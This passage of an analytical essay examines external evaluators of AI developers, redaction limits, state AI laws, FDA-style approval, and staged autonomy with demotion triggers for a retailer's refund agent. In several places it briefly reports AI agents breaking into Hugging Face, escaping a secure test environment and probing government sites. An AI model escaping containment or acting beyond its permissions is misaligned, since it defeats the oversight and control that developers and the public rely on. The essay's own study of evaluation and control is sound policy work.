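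Goodfire's case shows how hard it can be to tell an independent evaluator from a contractor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI may get excellent technical help from Goodfire, but outsiders should not count that help as an independent check.

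#### What evaluators may publish

Assessors' publication rights have improved. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included contract terms that required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Under the new terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

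Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap, because the Hugging Face break-in began during internal testing. But Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so at least one body that can halt a release will see them.

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for more than eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and they guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

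METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR started the assessment in August, and Anthropic could redact anything in the report that was not public. In October, Anthropic announced narrower terms, which set the categories for redaction in advance, such as customer data and model architectures.

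The estimate is relevant to one of Anthropic's own thresholds. Under version 3.4, a model can count as "highly capable" if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review if the Risk Report is heavily redacted. METR can estimate the pace, but Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

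A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

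Anthropic's worry about competitors explains why it would not publish the evidence, but is a weaker reason to refuse to share it confidentially. Drug companies routinely give the FDA their manufacturing secrets, which the agency must keep confidential. The difference is that the FDA can withhold approval until it gets them.

#### Was OpenAI's access narrower than promised?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the November agreements fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an OpenAI employee not on the approved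 list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. An OpenAI employee said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

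A narrow scope is reasonable for a first trial and can protect security, but it doesn't match Altman's promise, as Transluce's own description of its access confirms. Mowshowitz likewise welcomes the pilots but insists that they don't fulfil the pledge. The limits on conversations with employees are the most worrying, because employees can point evaluators to problems that nobody thought to include in the agreed scope.

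Employees must also feel safe talking to evaluators. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), describes how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. One of them had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Koch works with whistleblowers and is not neutral. Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

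### What laws and agreements require

Evaluators may soon have more work, because governments are starting to require or request outside checks. In September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December.

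Three states have gone further and passed laws. The details in the table come from The Paypers' article *New York RAISE Act* (2026), except those on the Illinois audits, which come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Measure | Start | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Signed September 2026 | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |
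| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Rules similar to New York's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

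None of these measures requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model or giving an agent more autonomy. The European Union's AI Act comes closer because the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market, but developers don't need its permission first.

If auditors check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a developer with a lax framework can pass easily. Koch similarly calls the Accord self-policing because a company in a voluntary system shares what it wants and hides the rest. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

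The state laws also cover only large developers of the most capable models. The refund retailer has to obey ordinary consumer law, but no state auditor will ask how it chose its agent's autonomy level.

### Should there be an FDA for AI?

Some researchers want a regulator that can refuse to approve a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on the FDA's methods in *Safe before sale* (2023). It proposed that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should have to show a regulator that their products are safe enough before they reach the market. The regulator would have access to the evidence throughout a product's life, and industry fees would help pay for its work.

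The AI Now Institute, a US research group, stressed another advantage in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). A drug company can't sell a new drug without approval, so the FDA can make it carry out studies it might not otherwise have paid for. The FDA also requires evidence that a drug works, while an AI company can usually sell a product without proving that it works as advertised.

A regulator could also weaken the argument from competition, because a careful company would lose less by waiting if every developer had to pass the same test. A chief executive has to consider revenue to keep the company in business, but the law could require the regulator to ignore the applicant's revenue, as drug law does in practice.

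The best-known sceptical analysis is *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, who led the study of FDA deadlines, and Carson Ezell. Under approval regulation, as they define it, a company must carry out a minimum of testing, and the government uses the results to decide whether to license the product. They found several reasons why this might suit the most advanced AI models poorly. The product is hard to define, and nobody can list all the possible harms, let alone estimate their probabilities. Harm can spread beyond the original product, and responsibility is divided among the companies that build, adapt and use a model.

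The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and trials test those uses. Doctors can prescribe the drug for other uses, but its maker generally can't promote it for them. A general-purpose model may write software at one company and decide refunds at a retailer, and the possible harms differ. A regulator could approve each use separately, but it would have too many to review. If it instead approved the model once for all uses, it would know little about the refund agent's permissions or the retailer's customers.

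Frequent updates are another difficulty, because an AI company may replace a model in less time than the FDA usually takes to review a new drug. The rules for medical devices offer a partial solution. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned software updates without a new application. This works best when the manufacturer can predict what an update will change, which is often difficult for AI models.

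Drugs mostly endanger the patients who take them, and those patients or their doctors can weigh the risk against the benefit to the patient. An AI agent can seriously harm people who never chose to use it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A regulator of AI agents would have to consider those people's interests too, which the FDA does only in limited cases.

Approval before sale would also come too late to prevent harm during development. The FDA regulates drug development as well as sale. A drug company must submit its plans before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency then has 30 days to block the trial. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to give notice before they grant a new model wide autonomy inside the company, and could have the power to object.

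Approval has drawbacks even where it is appropriate. Large companies can afford long applications more easily than small companies can, so requiring a licence may protect them from competition. A national regulator can't stop a developer abroad from building a dangerous model. Regulators can also come under pressure from politicians, industry and deadlines, as the FDA has.

These objections are stronger against a regulator that tries to approve every AI product than against one that covers a few developers of the most capable models, whose failures could harm millions of people. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from other kinds of regulation and improving the tests first. Regulators could gain some of the experience they need from the new audit and incident-reporting laws, but a serious accident could happen before they have learned enough.

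### Roles at a large developer

Until a regulator can refuse an increase in autonomy, the company has to give someone inside it the power to do so. The following division of responsibility would suit decisions about a new model or about a change to the default autonomy of an agent that many customers use.

| Role | Responsibility | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Product and research leaders | Propose the change and explain who would benefit | No vote on safety |
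| Safety officer | Signs the safety finding and can stop an agent at any time | Reports to the board committee, not to the product leaders |
| Embedded evaluators | See the same evidence before the decision and publish their own finding | Do not decide |
| Chief executive | Decides whether to go ahead with a change the safety officer has cleared | Cannot approve a change over the officer's objection |
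| Board committee or trust with no financial stake | Hears appeals from the officer, the executive or the evaluators, and chooses the evaluators | Must publish its reasons if it goes ahead despite an evaluator's objection |

The chief executive can still refuse for any reason, including cost. Commercial judgement belongs in the choice among changes that the safety officer considers acceptable, and this division keeps it there. It also involves the board committee earlier. At Anthropic, the board normally hears of a decision after the executives have made it, when reversing it would embarrass them and might disappoint customers.

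The arrangement could fail if the committee hears only from executives, so evaluators should report to it directly, as Transluce will at OpenAI. A timid safety officer could also block useful work. The chief executive's right to appeal reduces that risk, as long as the committee asks for evidence about the agent and does not accept lost revenue as grounds.

### Roles at the retailer

At the retailer, the refunds manager, as the business owner, proposes the promotion and explains how the process works. Internal auditors sign the finding on serious errors. A committee of three, chaired by the operations director, then decides. The director is a reasonable chair if they answer for both the cost of approvals and the number of customer complaints. The second member could be the head of customer complaints, whose department sees the wrongful refusals, and the third could come from information security.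 The retailer doesn't need a trust or a resident evaluator.

All three must agree to a promotion. The refunds manager has no vote but can withdraw the proposal at any time. The head of complaints can also send the agent back to level 2 without waiting for a meeting. Based on the current figures, the committee could let the agent decide claims of up to $100, but not larger ones.

The company that built the agent's underlying model should have no say in the promotion. It may earn more when the agent does more work, and it doesn't know the retailer's customers. But the retailer needs the company's help, and should ask for a contract that requires notice before the model changes.

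A shop with ten employees can't fill all these roles. Its owner proposes the promotion, keeps the savings and makes the decision. The owner can ask the shop's accountant to find someone to check a sample of past refunds. The owner can also let the agent pay small claims but leave every refusal to a person. The owner is then risking mostly the shop's own money, which an owner is entitled to do.

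## Grant autonomy in steps and withdraw it when needed

The retailer's committee has to decide about the refund agent before it knows everything that could go wrong. Under option B, the agent would decide claims of up to $100 alone, and the audits so far do not rule out 2.5 serious errors a week. Drug regulators face similar doubts about every new medicine. They let more people take it as the evidence grows, and they can withdraw it if later evidence is bad.

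### From a few volunteers to the whole market

An AI agent can go through stages similar to those of a drug trial. A company usually first gives a new drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find a safe dose. In the second phase, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works. The third phase often involves thousands of patients and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

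| Drug | Refund agent | Customers exposed each week |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | The agent decides past requests again, and nobody acts on its decisions | None |
| Phase 1 | The agent recommends, and staff approve everything | 10,000, each protected by a clerk's check |
| Phase 2 | The agent decides one small claim in ten alone | 800 |
| Phase 3 | The agent decides a random half of small claims, and staff decide the rest | 4,000 |
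| Approval, with monitoring | The agent decides all small claims, and auditors check a sample | 8,000 |

The random split in the fourth row would let the retailer compare the agent fairly with the clerks, which it cannot do by auditing the agent alone.

Regulators can also approve a drug with restrictions. Natalizumab, the multiple sclerosis drug that can lead to a deadly brain infection, returned to the US market only for patients, doctors and clinics that enrolled in a safety programme. Monitoring continues after approval because trials miss rare harms. Merck withdrew Vioxx after it had been on sale for five years.

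### Approval on indirect evidence

The FDA created its accelerated approval pathway in 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better, provided there is evidence from a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check the prediction. The refund agent's 97% acceptance rate is also a kind of surrogate for the accuracy that customers care about.

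Some patients have gained a great deal from early access. Merck credits the FDA's accelerated approval pathway with making its cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026). *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that early access to cancer drugs gave Medicare patients 76,164 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain.

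The confirmatory trials have a poorer record. The US health department's inspector general examined every accelerated approval by the FDA's drug centre up to 2021 in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Trials for four drugs were between five and nearly twelve years late. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) describes a study that followed cancer drugs for more than five years each.

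| Source | Approvals covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG | 278 applications, 1992–2021 | 104 had unfinished trials, 35 of them late; companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of the 278 |
| AACR | 46 cancer drugs, 2013–2017 | 43% showed a clinical benefit; 63% won full approval; 22% left the market; 15% were unresolved |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 uses of cancer drugs, 2012–2020 | 45% of patients got a drug that extends survival; 17% got one for a use that was later withdrawn |

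In the second row, the FDA gave full approval to about 29 drugs, although only about 20 had been shown to help patients live longer or better. It often accepted another indirect measure, such as the time until a tumour grows. Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, warned that the agency gives up much of its leverage when it grants full approval, because it then becomes harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

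An FDA official defended the agency's record in Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation*, saying that only 6% of products approved at least ten years earlier were still on sale without confirmation. Some of those were antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which researchers can hardly test without an outbreak. But ten years is a long time for patients to take a drug that may not work.

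Delay is a warning sign. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest. The committee should worry for the same reason if a business owner keeps postponing the refund agent's audits.

### What the 2022 reform changed

A law Congress passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

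The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* lets the FDA use that procedure if a trial fails to confirm the benefit, if other evidence shows a problem with the drug, or if the company advertises it misleadingly. The FDA can also use it if the company fails to pursue the trial with due diligence, so the agency does not have to prove that a drug is harmful or useless when the company has neglected the trial meant to find out.

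The company keeps the right to an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal. The appeal goes to the commissioner or to someone who took no part in the proposal to withdraw the drug. The public can also comment.

Companies have contested a withdrawal only three times. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that, before the reform, the process took 11 months for Avastin as a breast cancer treatment and 30 months for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, took seven months under the new rules. One case is too few to show that the law sped up the process, especially as the FDA had begun withdrawing more cancer approvals before Congress acted. The agency's main draft guidance on the pathway, from 2024, was still not final in May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

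### Aduhelm

The best-known failure of the pathway is Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. It removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials because an independent committee's analysis suggested they were unlikely to show that the drug slowed patients' decline. Biogen and the FDA then re-examined the data together.

The FDA took Aduhelm to its outside advisers in November 2020, and none of them voted to recommend traditional approval. The agency's statisticians had concerns about inconsistent results, and an internal expert council also responded unfavourably in April 2021. The FDA then switched to the accelerated pathway. After about three weeks of review on that basis, it approved the drug on 7 June because the drug reduced amyloid, and three advisers resigned.

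Biogen priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year. AJMC (2024) cited estimates that the drug would be cost-effective at between $8,900 and $21,500. Medicare restricted coverage, and sales were disappointing. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial (Biogen, 2024). It said the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness. Pharma Manufacturing's *Biogen discontinues controversial Aduhelm* (2024) reported that the company had considered the time and money the trial still needed.

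The evidence was weak regardless of Biogen's meetings with the FDA. Relying on a surrogate makes most sense when nobody can yet measure the real benefit. Biogen had already tried to measure it in two large trials, and the FDA turned to the surrogate after its advisers found those results unpersuasive. The retailer would make a similar mistake if its audits went badly and the committee then promoted the agent because of its acceptance rate.

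The evidence of company influence comes from *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report on an 18-month investigation by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce. Investigators counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in one year, and the FDA had not properly recorded all of them. The FDA and Biogen also jointly wrote a briefing document for the advisers, which gave Biogen an early view of the FDA's position. Biogen hoped Aduhelm's revenue would peak at $18 billion a year.

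None of this proves that Biogen's money or access changed the decision. The FDA's internal review found the amount of collaboration unusual and the joint document inappropriate, but the contacts before the advisers' meeting appropriate. The agency told ABC News that it had based the decision on its scientific evaluation. It had even recommended approving the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested it only in the early stages and some Biogen staff doubted that the label should be so broad. FDA staff may have become less objective about the drug by working on it so closely, without thinking about Biogen's revenue at all.

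The inspector general later looked for similar problems in a sample of 24 drugs. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identified three drugs: Aduhelm, Makena and Exondys 51, a treatment for muscular dystrophy. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its reviewers or advisers. BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs* noted that Exondys 51 was still on sale eight years after approval, with no confirmation that it works.

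Biogen ended Aduhelm's confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug helped patients. The refund agent's business owner should not be able to cancel the audits while keeping the agent running.

### A time-limited grant for option B

The committee can set out the terms of option B in a short document before launch. Suppose the $6,000 a week for daily checks pays for 1,000 audits, and small refunds normally total about $40,000 a day.

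| Term | Option B |
|---|---|
| Scope | Refund claims of up to $100; no access to bank details |
| Spending caps | $60,000 a day in total; $200 per customer per month |
| Monitoring | 1,000 randomly chosen small claims audited each week |
| Review | Week 9 |
| Expiry | End of week 13, unless the committee renews the grant |

The daily cap limits the retailer's losses between audits. If fraudsters find wording that fools the agent, they can take about $20,000 more than a normal day's refunds before the agent stops issuing them. A clerk then reviews the remaining claims, so honest customers can still get their refunds.

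If an agent's autonomy expires every quarter, the business owner has to bring fresh evidence to renew it. Without an expiry date, someone has to make the case for taking autonomy away, probably against the owner's wishes. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* recommends expiry dates.

The Agentic Trust Framework demotes a level 4 agent after any significant incident, but people may argue about what counts as significant when money depends on the answer. The retailer should therefore base its triggers for demotion on numbers or plain events wherever possible.

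| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for restoring autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Two serious errors in the last 4,000 audited claims | Staff approve every claim | A fix, then 4,800 clean audits of the new version |
| More than 267 wrongful refusals a week, estimated over four weeks | The agent pays claims, but staff decide every proposed refusal | An estimate of 230 or fewer in tests |
| Payments reach the daily cap | The agent stops paying | Staff find the cause |
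| The model behind the agent changes | Staff approve every claim | 4,800 clean audits of the new version |
| The agent acts outside its permissions | Engineers switch it off | Security staff find and close the gap |
| The audits are late or incomplete at week 13 | The grant expires | The missing audits |

The first trigger balances missed problems against false alarms. An agent that makes five serious errors a week, the most the committee allows, has about a 71% chance of setting it off in any four-week period, compared with about 3% for an agent that makes one every two weeks. After a fix, the retailer needs 4,800 clean audits because the rule of three then gives an upper bound of five serious errors in 8,000 small claims.

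The figure of 267 comes from the committee's weights, which subtract 0.3 points for each extra wrongful refusal. Another 37 on top of the expected 230 would eliminate option B's 11-point lead over option A. Four weeks of audits would usually give an estimate within about 40 of the true number, so a trigger much closer to 230 would often go off by chance.

Any one of the three committee members should be able to demote the agent, but all three should have to agree to restore its autonomy. The business owner can appeal, as a drug company can, but the agent stays demoted during the appeal.

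### Why withdrawal is harder than refusal

Reducing an agent's autonomy is technically easy. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent runs inside a harness, software that turns the model's outputs into actions and can hold an action until a person approves it. The retailer's engineers could switch approvals back on in minutes, but the clerks who would give them may have left months earlier.

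Before the agent is promoted, refusing option B means forgoing a saving of $18,000 a week that the retailer has never had. A year after the promotion, the saving is in the budget, and customers expect an answer in two minutes. Suppose 24 clerks used to approve the small claims and the retailer needs six weeks to replace them. If it demotes the agent, 48,000 claims will pile up in that time. A manager who expects that backlog has a strong incentive to dismiss a serious error as a one-off.

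This problem grows with the agent's commercial value, because an organisation will rebuild its work faster around an agent that saves or earns more, and will lose more by stopping it. Stopping an agent that sells products would also cut revenue, and other departments may have hired people expecting that revenue.

Users can also resist a withdrawal. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA bypassed the usual withdrawal procedure and demanded that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys, its gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. Patients and parents campaigned to get it back, and the agency then allowed treatment again for patients who could still walk, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe. The families had few other options, so their objections deserved a hearing. But a regulator that has to improvise a withdrawal under such pressure may struggle to stick to its decision.

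The retailer should arrange a fallback before launch and subtract its cost from the expected saving. It could move most of the clerks to other departments, keep them trained and agree that they will return within two days when needed. If this costs $3,000 a week, option B saves a net $15,000 a week. If a reliable fallback would cost more than the agent saves, promoting the agent would lose money. The retailer could also plan to pay every claim under $20 without a check during an emergency, which would risk only its own money.

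A fallback that nobody has used may not work. Once a quarter, the retailer could switch the agent off for a day and have clerks decide everything. The drill would show how long customers wait and whether the clerks still know the job. It would also give auditors a fresh sample of human decisions to compare with the agent's. The finance department could treat the saving as temporary until the committee has renewed the grant at least twice.

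### Waymo and OpenAI

California withdrew some autonomy from Waymo's driverless taxis in November 2026, even though the company's own safety analyses had found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The state barred the taxis from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

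The freeway ban can be justified despite Waymo's good record. An average over millions of miles is weak evidence of how the cars behave at a closed freeway, and a near miss there is a reason to act before someone dies. But the ban increases the risk of crashes if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. California limited that risk by removing only freeway access, and Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The refund agent's triggers are similarly limited. If it wrongly refuses too many claims, it loses the power to refuse them but can still pay them.

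OpenAI has withdrawn autonomy from its own models. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each use separately. It acknowledged that the tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it also adopted a rule that staff must pause a training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

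These measures did not prevent another escape from a secure test environment in September, which Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI paused training of its latest models late that month, its second halt in three months. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

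The pause shows that a company can stop valuable work even under heavy competition. However, a company's confidence is a vague condition for restarting, and outsiders cannot check it as they could a set number of clean audits. OpenAI paused research, and pausing the products its customers pay for would also have been a harder test.

### Are companies becoming more cautious?

A survey by the technology news site VentureBeat suggests that some organisations are becoming more cautious about giving agents autonomy. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of respondents in August 2026 either let agents change live systems based on automated checks alone or were building towards this within a year, down from 75% in July. Both percentages exclude organisations that don't use autonomous agents.

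About 118 of the 140 respondents to the August survey worked at organisations with such agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and this sample was not random, because VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of self-selected readers and panel members each month. The share also fell among respondents with the final say over buying AI, from 88% to 61%, so the larger proportion of them in August doesn't explain the overall fall.

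The survey counts permission and plans together. Of the August respondents with agents, 32% already allowed such changes, but only in certain low-risk cases, and 24% were working towards them. The fall could therefore be largely due to abandoned plans, so it is not evidence that companies took autonomy away from agents that already had it.

Respondents had grounds for caution. Among those whose organisations test agents or other AI features before release, 61% had seen at least one pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected customers in the previous year. The survey doesn't give the number of successful releases, so the 61% is not a failure rate.

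### When trials never end

A procedure with this many checks could keep useful agents restricted indefinitely. A committee can keep asking for another month of audits. Each model update restarts the count, so an agent whose model changes every two months might never finish. While the agent stays restricted, customers wait two days for answers it could give them in two minutes. Accelerated approval exists because similar caution was keeping promising drugs from dying patients.

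The committee can reduce this risk by writing the conditions for expansion at the same time as the triggers for demotion. If the agent meets the conditions by the review date, it should get the extra autonomy unless a member gives a specific reason against it based on new evidence. The retailer can also speed up the work after a model update by running the new version on past requests, and it can reduce the number of weekly audits after several clean quarters.

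The refund agent's next step would be to decide claims above $100. If the first 13 weeks bring 13,000 more clean audits of small claims, the upper bound on serious errors in those claims will fall to about one a week. The limit is five a week in total, which leaves four for larger claims. By the rule of three, the retailer would need 1,500 clean audits of larger claims to show that they stay within that limit, and it already has 400. The other 1,100 would cost $6,600 at $6 each. Full automation would save another $12,000 a week, so the retailer doesn't need to skip the audits to save money.

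A low number of serious errors would not be enough to justify full automation, because it would also wrongly refuse an expected 260 claims a week. On the committee's weights, full automation would match option B only if wrongful refusals fell to about 229 a week, roughly as many as option B already causes. The agent would therefore have to refuse no more valid large claims than the clerks do. If it can't, the committee could let it pay large claims on its own and leave refusals to staff.
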